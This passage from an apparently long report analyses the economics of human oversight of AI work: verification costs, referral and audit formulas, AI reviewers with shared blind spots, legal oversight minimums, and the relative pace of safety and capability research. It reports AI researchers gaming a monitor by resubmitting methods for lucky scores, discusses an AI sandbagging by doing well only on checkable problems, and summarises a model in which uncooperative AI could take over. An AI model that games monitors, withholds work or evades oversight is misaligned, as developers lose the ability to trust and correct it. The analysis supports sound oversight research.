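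Firms automate a task when automating it costs less than the wage, and they can afford to verify it when verifying it costs less than a budget B. The paper's main measure of risk is the gap between the share of tasks that firms can automate at below the wage and the share they can afford to verify. For example, suppose firms can now automate a quarter of all tasks and verify half. If K grows fourfold and nothing else changes, they can automate every task but still verify only half. Firms then have an incentive to use AI for the other half without checking the results.

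The paper also argues that automation reduces the supply of future reviewers. People learn to recognise mistakes partly by doing the work themselves, so a firm that automates junior jobs stops training the senior staff it will later need. In the model, experience grows with hands-on work and deliberate practice, and fades at a constant rate. In the long run it settles at

X = (hands-on work + practice)/rate of fading.

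If automation removes two thirds of the hands-on work and nothing replaces it, experience eventually falls by two thirds and the cost to verify triples, though this could take a long time. If experience fades by 10 per cent a year, the cost is about 35 per cent higher after five years and 73 per cent higher after ten. AI systems may change far more than the reviewers do over those ten years.

The results depend on assumptions as well as on deduction:

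| Claim | Status in the model |
|---|---|
| AI systems can eventually do every task cheaply | Derived, given that the cost to automate falls in proportion to K |
| Less hands-on work makes verification dearer | Derived, if the wage stays fixed |
| Automation reduces hands-on work | Assumed |
| More computing power does not make human verification cheaper | Assumed |
| AI systems drift from what people intend as the gap widens | Assumed |
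| Drift is much faster when AI systems check each other | Assumed, with no estimate of how much faster |

In an extension, the paper relaxes the condition about wages and lets experts' pay rise faster than their experience. If pay rises with experience to the power of 1.5, doubling a reviewer's experience raises the cost of verification by 41 per cent. A loss of experience would then make each check cheaper, the opposite of the main model's result.

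### Whether verification stays tied to human time

The paper's conclusion that human verification will limit growth depends on the fourth row of the table. It is also partly a result of how the paper defines verification. When a check becomes measurable, as when programmers replace a manual inspection with an automatic test, the paper counts it as execution, which machines can do, instead of verification. People therefore do all the remaining verification by definition. How much checking will stay unmeasurable is an open question for developers.

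A small change to this assumption also changes the result. Suppose more computing power makes verification slightly cheaper, so that the cost to verify falls in proportion to K^0.1. A thousandfold increase in K then halves the cost to verify, while the cost to automate falls to a thousandth. In the earlier example, firms can now verify half of all tasks. If tasks are spread evenly by how long their outcomes take to become clear, a fourfold increase in K lets firms automate everything and verify 57 per cent of tasks. A 32-fold increase lets them verify 71 per cent, and about a thousandfold increase lets them verify everything. The gap between what firms can automate and what they can verify therefore opens quickly and closes slowly, whereas in the original model it closes only if people gain experience, the budget grows or outcomes become clear sooner.

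There are good reasons to expect some fall in the cost of verification. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof regardless of how it was found, and better monitoring tools can reveal a failure sooner. The paper recommends investing in such tools. It also points out that reviewers' corrections become training data for automating the work they review, and the same data could train better automated reviewers. But none of this guarantees that the cost will fall fast enough. In the modified example, firms go through a long period in which AI systems can do far more than anyone can afford to check.

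### Passing hard cases to people

Reviewing a fixed fraction of outputs wastes time on easy cases. A developer could instead let AI systems do the routine work and refer the problems they cannot solve to a person. Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, trace the modern theory of such hierarchies to the economist Luis Garicano. In his model from 2000, the number of layers in a firm and the number of workers under each manager depend on the cost of acquiring knowledge and the cost of passing problems upwards. Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs later added AI systems to the model, which can either attempt routine problems or serve as experts for the exceptions.

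When AI systems attempt the problems and people handle the exceptions, one person can cover

1/[h(1 − z)]

systems, where z is the share of cases that a system solves without help and h is the human time per referred case, relative to the time a system spends on each case. If a system takes an hour per case and a person takes 15 minutes per referral, h is 0.25.

| Share solved without help | Systems per person, h = 0.25 | Systems per person, h = 1 |
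|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 2 |
| 90% | 40 | 10 |
| 99% | 400 | 100 |

The last column also shows that if the systems become four times as fast while people do not, each person covers a quarter as many systems but the same number of cases per day.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) allows a rough estimate of z. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one human intervention. This puts z for such tasks below 50 per cent, because including failures would only lower the unaided share. However, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the sessions and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. Some interventions may also have been changes of plan rather than help the AI needed. The data cover research in general, not safety work specifically.

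The same report gives a ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday across the research organisation in mid-August. This ratio does not measure how many systems a person can supervise, because researchers also did other work and a day of agent runtime is not equivalent to a day of human labour.

The formula assumes that a system detects all of its failures. Suppose z is 90 per cent but the system detects only four fifths of its failures. It then refers 8 per cent of cases instead of 10, so one person appears able to cover 50 systems instead of 40. If each system handles one case an hour, those 50 systems together release about one wrong answer an hour that nobody examines. A system that detected none of its failures would refer no cases, and the formula would imply that one person could oversee any number of such systems.

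To catch the silent errors, people also have to audit the cases that a system does not refer. If q is the share of cases referred and v is the review time, measured in the same units as h, one person can cover

1/[hq + vf(1 − q)]

systems. With six-minute reviews, v is 0.1. Auditing every unreferred case reduces the number of systems per person from 50 to about 9. Auditing 2 per cent reduces it only to 46, but misses 98 per cent of the silent errors. Even if the systems never needed help, a person who checked everything could cover no more than ten. The large savings in the table are therefore available only to a developer with independent evidence that its systems refer the right cases.

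### AI reviewers checked by people

Developers can also use AI systems to do the audit and have people examine what those systems flag. Versions of this are already common in software. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 39 to 46 per cent of software developers used AI to write review comments with a person involved, depending on the kind of use, and 13 to 23 per cent let AI do it autonomously. Many still spent time on verification, since 89 per cent checked whether AI comments on the code they reviewed were valid.

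The saving can be very large. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 daily items are faulty, and an AI reviewer catches 90 per cent of the faults but also flags 1 per cent of the sound items. Examining the 1,890 flagged items then takes 24 people, instead of the 1,250 needed to examine every item. The AI reviewer misses 100 faulty items a day.

As with the layered monitors described earlier, adding AI reviewers helps much less if they miss the same faults. The next table compares reviewers whose errors are independent with reviewers that share a blind spot covering 5 per cent of all faults. In both cases, each reviewer alone misses 10 per cent of faults.

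| AI reviewers | Faults missed, independent errors | Faults missed, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 53 |
| 3 | 1 | 50 |

If the developer accepts at most ten missed faults a day, two independent AI reviewers are enough, and 37 people can examine everything they flag. If the AI reviewers share the blind spot, no number of them is enough. People would have to search the unflagged items too, and unless they knew where to look, they would need to check 81 per cent of them. The developer would then need about 1,020 people, so the AI reviewers would reduce the original workforce by less than a fifth.

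The AI system that did the work may also share the blind spot. If it wrote a faulty program because it misunderstood a security rule, a reviewer built from the same model may misunderstand the rule too. Agreement among the reviewers is therefore not evidence that the work is free of such errors. A developer can look for these errors by planting known faults, or by having people examine a sample of items that every AI reviewer passed. It can then reduce them by using reviewers from a different model family or giving reviewers information that the original system lacked.

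People can also adopt the AI's errors. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* cites research by Agarwal and colleagues on dividing decisions between people and predictive systems. They found that people make less effort when they see a confident AI prediction, and that most of the benefit comes from giving each case to whichever is better suited to it. For oversight, this suggests that some reviewers should give their verdict without first seeing the AI's.

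### How much of the job to leave to people

In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Wensu Li and colleagues attribute the advantage of partial automation to the rising cost of accuracy. A moderately accurate AI system may be cheap, but each further improvement takes more data and computing power than the last. In simplified notation, the cost of a job is

W × [1 − δ(1 − u)] + cost of the AI system,

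where W is what the job would cost with people alone, δ is the share of it that AI could do, and u is the fraction of that share still left to people.

Suppose a company spends $10 million a year on human checking, and AI could do 80 per cent of that work. An AI system that leaves a fraction u of the automatable work to people costs $80,000 divided by u. Leaving a tenth to people requires an $800,000 system and brings the total cost to $3.6 million, the lowest possible. Leaving a hundredth requires an $8 million system and brings the total to $10.1 million, slightly more than using people for everything.

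If the company had ten times as much to check and the AI system cost the same, the cheapest arrangement would leave people about 3 per cent of the automatable work instead of 10 per cent. Their hours on that work would still roughly triple, because the volume would have grown faster than their share fell.

Li and colleagues calibrated the model to 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations, using a survey of 3,778 experts to establish how accurately each task must be done. If each firm develops its own system, it is worth automating work that accounts for about 11 per cent of the pay for these tasks, and most of the saving comes from partial automation. The percentage rises sharply when many firms share one system.

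In the model, an AI system saves labour in proportion to how much it reduces the uncertainty a person has to resolve. Choosing between 16 equally likely explanations for a failure takes four yes-or-no distinctions, and choosing between two takes one, so an AI system that narrows 16 explanations to two would save about three quarters of the reviewer's time. This estimate is reasonable for routine classification, but in oversight the true explanation may not be on the shortlist, in which case the reviewer would quickly reach a wrong conclusion.

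Montes de Oca (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Human Headcount and Stochastic AI Resource Capacity*, treats review as a limit on how much AI output each person can use. A software company divides a fixed budget between engineers and tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process and that AI companies charge for. With N engineers and T million tokens per engineer per month,

output = A × N^(α + β) × T^β × e^(−λT).

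A measures the company's general efficiency, α and β measure how strongly output responds to engineers and tokens, and λ measures how quickly AI output overloads the people who review it. Output rises with token use until T = β/λ, beyond which the extra review lowers output by more than the extra AI work raises it. With the paper's illustrative values of β = 0.4 and λ = 0.008, output peaks at 50 million tokens per engineer per month. Doubling usage to 100 million would lower output by 12 per cent.

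In the CES models, extra AI labour at worst adds almost nothing, but in this model it can do damage, so cheaper tokens do not lead the company to replace all its engineers. If α is 0.6, an engineer costs $15,000 a month and spending is predictable, the best usage is about 17 million tokens per engineer at $300 per million tokens and 49 million at $3. Further price cuts barely change the best usage. To use more AI labour productively, the company has to hire more people or make review easier. If better tools halved λ, the limit would double from 50 million to 100 million tokens per engineer.

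The model also allows for unpredictable token spending. A company that wants to stay within its budget has to keep money in reserve. Each extra engineer adds to that reserve, so greater volatility leads the company to hire fewer engineers and buy more tokens for each. However, Montes de Oca shows that if volatility grows in proportion to planned usage, greater volatility instead reduces tokens per engineer and leaves headcount almost unchanged.

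All the parameters are illustrative, and λ is the hardest to measure. The model also assumes that all engineers are identical and have the same review load, which rules out the specialist reviewers and shared queues that a safety team might use.

### Legal minimums of human labour

A law can require human oversight even where a developer would rather not have it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, and can disregard their output or stop them. High-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring, so the article matters more for AI systems that companies sell or deploy than for safety research inside a laboratory. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products,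 as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

In an economic model, such a duty becomes a lower limit on H. The developer chooses the cheapest mix of human and AI labour that does the required work while keeping H at or above the limit. The law has no effect if the developer would have employed more people than that anyway. Banerjee and Singh find that differences in risk between tasks can sustain a mix of human and AI workers without any required human fraction, so a legal minimum affects staffing only where those commercial reasons are too weak to meet it.

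The form of the limit matters as much as its size. A rule might require a fixed number of overseers or human review of a given fraction of outputs. Suppose people cost $100 an hour and AI systems check every item, using six human-equivalent minutes for each. The table compares a fixed staff of 25 with a mandatory human audit of 2 per cent of items.

| Daily items and price of an AI hour | Human cost share, fixed staff | Human cost share, 2% audit |
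|---|---|---|
| 100,000 items, $1 | 67% | 67% |
| 800,000 items, $1 | 20% | 67% |
| 800,000 items, 10 cents | 71% | 95% |

Under the fixed rule, the human share of cost shrinks as output grows, although cheaper AI can raise it again. Under the audit rule, human hours grow as fast as output, and the human share of cost approaches 100 per cent as AI becomes cheaper. The audit rule makes people and AI perfect complements by law, requiring them in fixed proportions no matter how well AI could replace people in practice.

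For most systems, Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify how many overseers are needed or what share of outputs they must check, so a modeller has to guess how much labour it requires. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must generally confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it. If each person takes one minute per match, confirming 100,000 matches a day would require 417 people working eight-hour days.

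A regulator could also make companies pay for more of the harm they cause. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that firms spend too little on verification because others bear part of the cost of failure, and that liability would raise the budget B. Each company could then choose the cheapest combination of people and tools for reducing the harm. But liability works poorly when nobody can trace a harm to its source or when the company can't afford to pay for it.

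If a law fixes the fraction of items audited but not the time per review, v, a company can comply while letting v fall from six minutes to ten seconds. Auditing 2 per cent of 800,000 items would then take six people instead of 200, and the records would still show that a person had approved every item in the sample.

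## The pace of automation in safety and capability research

AI labour can do safety research but also capability research, which makes AI systems more powerful. If it speeds up capability research more than safety research, less safety research is done before each new generation of models arrives, even though safety research is faster than before. A developer therefore needs to know how quickly automation advances in each field, as well as how many people it can replace.

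### The research equation

Growth economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = θ × L^λ × A^φ.

A is the stock of knowledge in a field, and dA/dt is how much research adds to it per year. L is research labour, with human and AI labour added together in human-equivalent hours, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. If people and AI systems are complements, L is instead the output of a CES function like those above. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. Doubling the labour doubles the new knowledge if λ is 1, but increases it by only 41 per cent if λ is 0.5. The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects further discovery. It is positive if earlier findings make new ones easier, and negative if researchers have already made the easy discoveries.

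Safety and capability research each need their own version:

safety: dA₁/dt = θ₁ × L₁^λ₁ × A₁^φ₁

capabilities: dA₂/dt = θ₂ × L₂^λ₂ × A₂^φ₂.

If λ is 0.5 in both fields, and AI multiplies labour by ten in capability research and by three in safety research, progress becomes 3.2 times as fast in capabilities and 1.7 times as fast in safety. The gap in progress is narrower than the gap in labour because more labour is wasted on duplicated work in the field that has more of it.

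Over several years, the gap also depends on φ. Suppose both stocks start at 1 and each would have grown by 0.1 in the first year without AI. With the extra labour, capability knowledge after ten years is 1.5 times safety knowledge if φ is 0 and 1.9 times if φ is 0.5. The ratio is higher in the second case because the faster field builds on its own results sooner.

The equation leaves out obsolescence, the δ in the stock equation at the start. In safety research, δ probably rises with the pace of capability research. If δ doubles, safety researchers have to produce twice as much new knowledge to keep the stock constant. At λ = 0.5, that takes four times the labour, which is more than the tripling in the example.

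Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that φ is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady growth in those industries has required more and more research effort. Estimating φ for safety research would require a measure of the stock of safety knowledge, and the field has not agreed on one.

### Feedback from better AI systems

Cunningham and colleagues extend the equation to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. In their version, A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a developer can reach the same capability with half the training compute. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems add to research effort, and the extra effort produces better algorithms.

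The strength of this loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If a 1 per cent gain at one step produces 0.5 per cent at the next, and each 1 per cent there produces 3 per cent at the step after, the two links together turn 1 per cent into 1.5. The paper calls an acceleration self-sustaining if growth keeps speeding up while human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. The condition is

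return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1.

The return to research equals λ/(1 − φ). On a steady growth path, it is also the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The paper's rough calibration assumes algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which gives a return of 1. The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying algorithmic efficiency by about 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to that score. The condition therefore holds if each extra point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

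Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on that last quantity, so they work out an upper estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's staff later reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Sixteen successive gains of 9 per cent make a fourfold gain, so the upper estimate is 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold. They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. Labour is also only one input to research, so total research effort would have risen by less than staff productivity.

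The comparison with the threshold is fragile, however. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that figure and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which is less than 9. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and they do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

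Several bottlenecks could weaken the loop as it runs. Developers may run short of data or compute, and people may still have to supply judgement that AI systems lack. AI may also improve only some of the algorithms that matter. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute. Making one of them a hundred times as efficient cuts the total by almost half, but further gains in that process save almost no compute. The paper predicts growth spurts, in which progress speeds up and then stalls until AI can improve the other process too.

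The model has no separate sector for safety research, and only part of the loop applies to it. More capable AI systems can add to the effort that goes into safety research, so a developer could estimate the gain per index point for its safety teams as well. But a better method for detecting sabotage does not usually make the next model a better researcher, so safety research lacks an equally strong loop of its own. If each point on the index added 9 per cent to effort in capability research but only 4 per cent in safety research, a 16-point rise would multiply effort by about 4 in capability research and about 1.9 in safety research.

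AI could plausibly automate capability research faster than safety research. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up narrow, easily checked work before work that requires broader abilities such as research judgement. Optimising a training algorithm is mostly narrow work, while deciding whether a safety test measures the right thing requires more judgement.

### Which fields may speed up first

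One informal forecast tries to rank five safety fields and five capability fields by how soon AI will make research in them ten times as fast. It scores each field from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where a high score means the factor favours an early speed-up. The forecaster spent about a week on the work, combined personal judgement with ratings from three AI models, and warned that the conclusions were highly uncertain.

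The table gives the weight of each factor and the average scores of the two groups.

| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on results | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Little need for extra compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Engineering rather than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Low risk of deliberate sabotage by AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
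| Plentiful data on the field | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

Software that lets AI models work as agents scores highest, at 7.35, followed by training efficiency at 7.09. Alignment theory scores lowest, at 4.04. Some safety research scores higher than some capability research, with tests for dangerous capabilities at 5.93 and improvements to pre-training algorithms at 5.37. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training, and research on it needs a lot of compute.

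Compute needs are the only factor that clearly favours safety research. A theorist needs hardly any chips, so extra AI labour is useful even if the developer cannot run more experiments. The result depends heavily on how much weight this factor gets:

| Weights | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.21 | 6.45 |
| All factors equal | 4.34 | 7.02 |
| Compute needs left out | 4.03 | 7.27 |
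| Clear feedback left out | 5.94 | 6.02 |
| Compute needs weighted 6 instead of 2.5 | 6.04 | 5.87 |

The order reverses once the weight on compute needs exceeds about 5.4. Without the feedback factor, the two groups are almost level, so the forecast depends largely on the assumption that safety results are harder to judge.

A weighted average also treats the factors as perfect substitutes. Alignment theory scores 10 for its low compute needs and 1.4 for feedback, and the high score makes up for much of the low one. But low compute needs may not help much if researchers cannot tell whether a theory is right. A weighted geometric mean, which corresponds to a Cobb–Douglas function, penalises low scores more. It lowers alignment theory's overall score from 4.0 to 2.7, but pre-training's only from 5.4 to 4.6.

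These scores rank fields but don't show when research in each will speed up or by how much. Safety researchers would be far less exposed if a capability field led by a month than if it led by two years. If new AI systems become good at every field at about the same time, the order will hardly matter.

### Research that is hard to evaluate

Carlsmith explains why unclear feedback delays automation. Much capability research is what he calls "number-go-up" work, which is judged mainly by whether a precise measure improved. Developers can train an AI system on that measure and also use it to check the system's output. Much safety research is more like ordinary science, in which someone has to judge whether an experiment supports a hypothesis. Conceptual work is harder still, for the reason given at the start.

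Developers can evaluate automated research by examining either its results or the system that produced them. People can judge a result directly or with help from other AI systems, but Carlsmith doubts that such help would enable average crowd workers to assess new work in string theory. Researchers can evaluate the system by testing it on problems where they can recognize good work, then studying whether it behaves the same way on problems where they can't. An AI system deliberately working against its developers could defeat this approach by doing well only on problems that people can check. It might also withhold good research it could do.

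Carlsmith takes some comfort in the evaluation problems that other sciences and capability research share, because companies that want to automate those fields will have commercial reasons to solve them. But the solutions may arrive after AI has already accelerated capability research, and mistakes in other fields may do less harm than mistakes in safety research. He therefore suggests automating experimental safety research first and using it to test evaluation methods, which could then help with conceptual work.

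Until researchers can show that AI evaluators are reliable, people have to validate the results that benchmarks can't settle. This limits safety research in a way that the research equation omits. If a developer has 10,000 hours of qualified reviewers' time a year and needs 50 hours to check whether one conceptual result is sound, it can rely on at most 200 new results a year, whether its AI systems produce 300 or 30,000. A capability team that scores its results automatically has no such limit. Adding AI researchers does not reduce the review time, although better methods can, as in oversight.

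Human validation may also fail. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated safety research could go wrong even if no AI system sabotages it. Alignment research includes important tasks without clear criteria for success, and many of them are hard to supervise. AI systems may make systematic errors in these tasks that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Bowkis and colleagues contrast this with a research programme that finds no solution, where the developer at least knows that it has failed and does not wrongly believe that the next model is safe. Counting validated results would then overstate the growth of A₁, because some of those results would be false.

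### Automated safety research in 2026

The best evidence that AI systems can do useful safety research comes from problems with clear scores. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested automated researchers based on Claude Opus 4.8 on ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). Five automated researchers worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier work, proposed training methods and tried each on a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the retrained model on several benchmarks and rejected methods that made it noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

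For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the AI researchers had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and persisted in most of the open-ended audits, in which another AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour over a multi-turn conversation.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen and colleagues then implemented and tested. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the AI researchers took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. Thirty AI runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 that chose their own direction.

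Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest between people and AI. The people could not see their scores and try again, while the AI result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which benefited from luck. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. Researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and resources, might have done better.

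AI researchers were still much cheaper, at about $4 an hour in model use compared with the $150 an hour paid to people. Five AI researchers working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, while one person working for eight hours cost $1,200. The $4 excludes the chips used for training, and neither price includes the work of building and validating the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues expect that people will still choose what to measure and will refine the methods that AI systems find.

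The experiment also has some bearing on λ. The AI researchers often converged on one approach, and 98 per cent of their methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own better answers. When Chen and colleagues stopped the five from reading one another's results, the share of the possible improvement they achieved fell from 23 to 17 per cent. AI researchers working in parallel may therefore duplicate a lot of work unless they share findings, though this comparison rests on single runs.

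A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the AI researcher had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. The study did not report any method from the 39 attempts. However, the monitor was itself an AI system, and Chen and colleagues note that their AI researchers were not trying hard to avoid detection.

In an early test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The audit covered only the ten failures, so the similar scores do not mean that the two versions were almost equally safe overall.

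Chen and colleagues also explain why progress may slow. Hundreds of attempts are feasible when each takes half an hour of training on one chip, but some dangerous failures may appear only when an AI agent works for several days, so each attempt would take much longer. Other failures have no benchmark because nobody has seen them yet. In both cases, safety research could keep improving and still fall behind capability research, where feedback comes faster.

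Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Such work often has no score to improve, and Bowkis and colleagues expect both people and AI systems to miss errors in it. The experiment therefore supports Carlsmith's optimism about research with reliable feedback but provides little evidence about conceptual work.

### How much AI has sped up capability research

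METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 to find out how much AI was accelerating the company's research. It reviewed internal data on models, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. Employees told METR that AI mostly assisted their research rather than working fully autonomously, though there were signs that autonomous work would soon become more important.

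If compute grew no faster than before, progress in algorithms and data must have accelerated more than overall progress did. Suppose algorithms and data had previously supplied half of the improvement and compute the other half. To double the overall pace with no change in compute's contribution, algorithms and data would have to contribute three times as much as before. At λ = 0.5, that would take nine times the research labour.

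The central estimate is that Anthropic's version of the Epoch index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Including models from other developers gives 1.4. METR offers two explanations for this lower figure, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less specialised in benchmarks than its competitors'.

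The most serious criticism is that outsiders cannot check the conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to verify, but argued in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the details would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster. METR also acknowledged that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that benchmarks may exaggerate real improvement because they favour tasks that are easy to check.

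Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models in METR's data make the acceleration much clearer. The data from public models alone could still fit a single jump followed by growth at the old rate. He was surprised that others were surprised, since Anthropic had already reported a substantial speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for example, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

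Other measures of AI's contribution are less reliable. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had criticised a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He calculates that, under standard economic models, this increase would more than double researchers' output. In a Cobb–Douglas function with an exponent of one third on coding, eight times the code exactly doubles output. He assumes that each line of code is worth as much as before, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

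None of these figures measures the pace of safety research. If safety research became 1.4 times as fast while capabilities improved twice as fast, developers would do 30 per cent less safety research for each step in capability. To restore the old ratio, a developer would have to move people or compute into safety work.

### Human labour in EleutherAI's oversight model

In August 2026, the non-profit research group EleutherAI published a model of whether oversight can keep up as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. The model divides this AI labour into cooperative labour, which tends to produce AI systems that people can oversee and correct, and uncooperative labour, which tends to produce systems that resist oversight. Cooperative labour and human labour also produce some uncooperative AI by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage. Monitoring finds some of the misbehaviour,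 and developers fix some of what it finds.

Monitoring accumulates as a stock, like safety knowledge. The labour that adds to it is

monitoring labour = cooperative AI labour + human labour/a,

where a is how productive AI labour is at monitoring compared with human labour. People and cooperative AI systems are therefore perfect substitutes in this task, as in the S = H + M function.

The model measures time by the growth of AI labour instead of in years. Its time variable is g = ln(AI labour now/AI labour at the start). EleutherAI calls this quantity σ, but it is unrelated to the elasticity of substitution. The model holds human labour fixed, so the ratio of human to AI labour falls in proportion to e^(−g).

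At the start, human labour is about five times AI labour. If a is 1 and 95 per cent of AI labour is cooperative, people supply 84 per cent of monitoring labour. Their share falls to 51 per cent when AI labour equals human labour, 10 per cent when AI labour is ten times as large and 1 per cent when it is a hundred times as large. This calculation holds human labour fixed, so it is not a forecast of how many people developers will employ.

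In EleutherAI's central case, the uncooperative share of AI labour starts at 5 per cent and eventually settles at about 25 per cent. The group treats anything above 10 per cent as high risk, a threshold it admits is somewhat arbitrary. The share crosses that threshold when AI labour is about ten times human labour. At the assumed growth rate, this happens roughly 1.4 years after the two are equal. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the long-run share.

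| Change to the central case | Long-run uncooperative share |
|---|---|
| None | About 25% |
| Half as much leakage from AI labour | Just under 10% |
| Uncooperative AI at least 30% less effective at reproducing itself | Under 10% |
| Three times as much monitoring | Under 10% |
| Fixing known problems six times as fast | Under 10%, but never below about 8% |
| Only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduces itself | About 1.5% |
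| Fixing known problems more slowly | Full takeover by uncooperative AI |

The 25 per cent result is more useful as a warning than as an estimate. EleutherAI has only weak evidence for several quantities in its model, especially leakage and the ability of uncooperative AI to reproduce itself. When it sampled uncertain values across their plausible ranges, 35 per cent of the simulated futures ended well. The model is least reliable for the worst outcomes, because it omits how developers would respond to widespread misbehaviour and how a large pool of uncooperative AI might obstruct them.

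EleutherAI also finds that changing only the human inputs does not keep the uncooperative share below 10 per cent in the long run. For the number of people, this follows almost directly because the model adds human and AI labour together. When AI labour is a hundred times human labour, doubling the number of people increases monitoring labour by only about 1 per cent.

If human and AI labour instead combined in a Cobb–Douglas function with equal exponents, doubling the number of people would raise monitoring labour by 41 per cent at any level of AI labour. But with human labour fixed, a hundredfold increase in AI labour would raise monitoring labour only tenfold, so monitoring would fall much further behind the systems it has to cover. The central case assumes perfect substitution, so it gives a higher estimate of the oversight possible with few people and a lower estimate of what hiring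 could add.

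## Forecasts of cost and labour shares

EleutherAI's model gives the share of monitoring work done by people. Forecasting how much they will be paid also requires prices and the size of the safety budget, which depends on how the developer weighs safety against capability.

### The human cost share in a task-based model

In the task-based model, a unit of each task costs the wage w if a person does it and the AI price r if an AI system does. A developer that keeps its costs as low as possible uses less of the expensive tasks. The quantity it buys of a task with price p is proportional to p^(−σ), where σ is again the elasticity between tasks. Spending is price times quantity, so it is proportional to p^(1−σ). People do a fraction 1 − β of the tasks and AI systems do the rest, which gives

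human cost share = (1 − β)w^(1−σ) / [(1 − β)w^(1−σ) + βr^(1−σ)].

The two-input function gave a similar spending ratio, but with a fixed weight in place of this formula's share of tasks. The table gives the human cost share for σ = 0.5 and a wage of 1.

| Price of an AI hour | 50% of tasks automated | 90% automated | 99% automated | 99.9% automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 76% | 26% | 3% | 0.3% |
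| 0.01 | 91% | 53% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.0001 | 99% | 92% | 50% | 9% |

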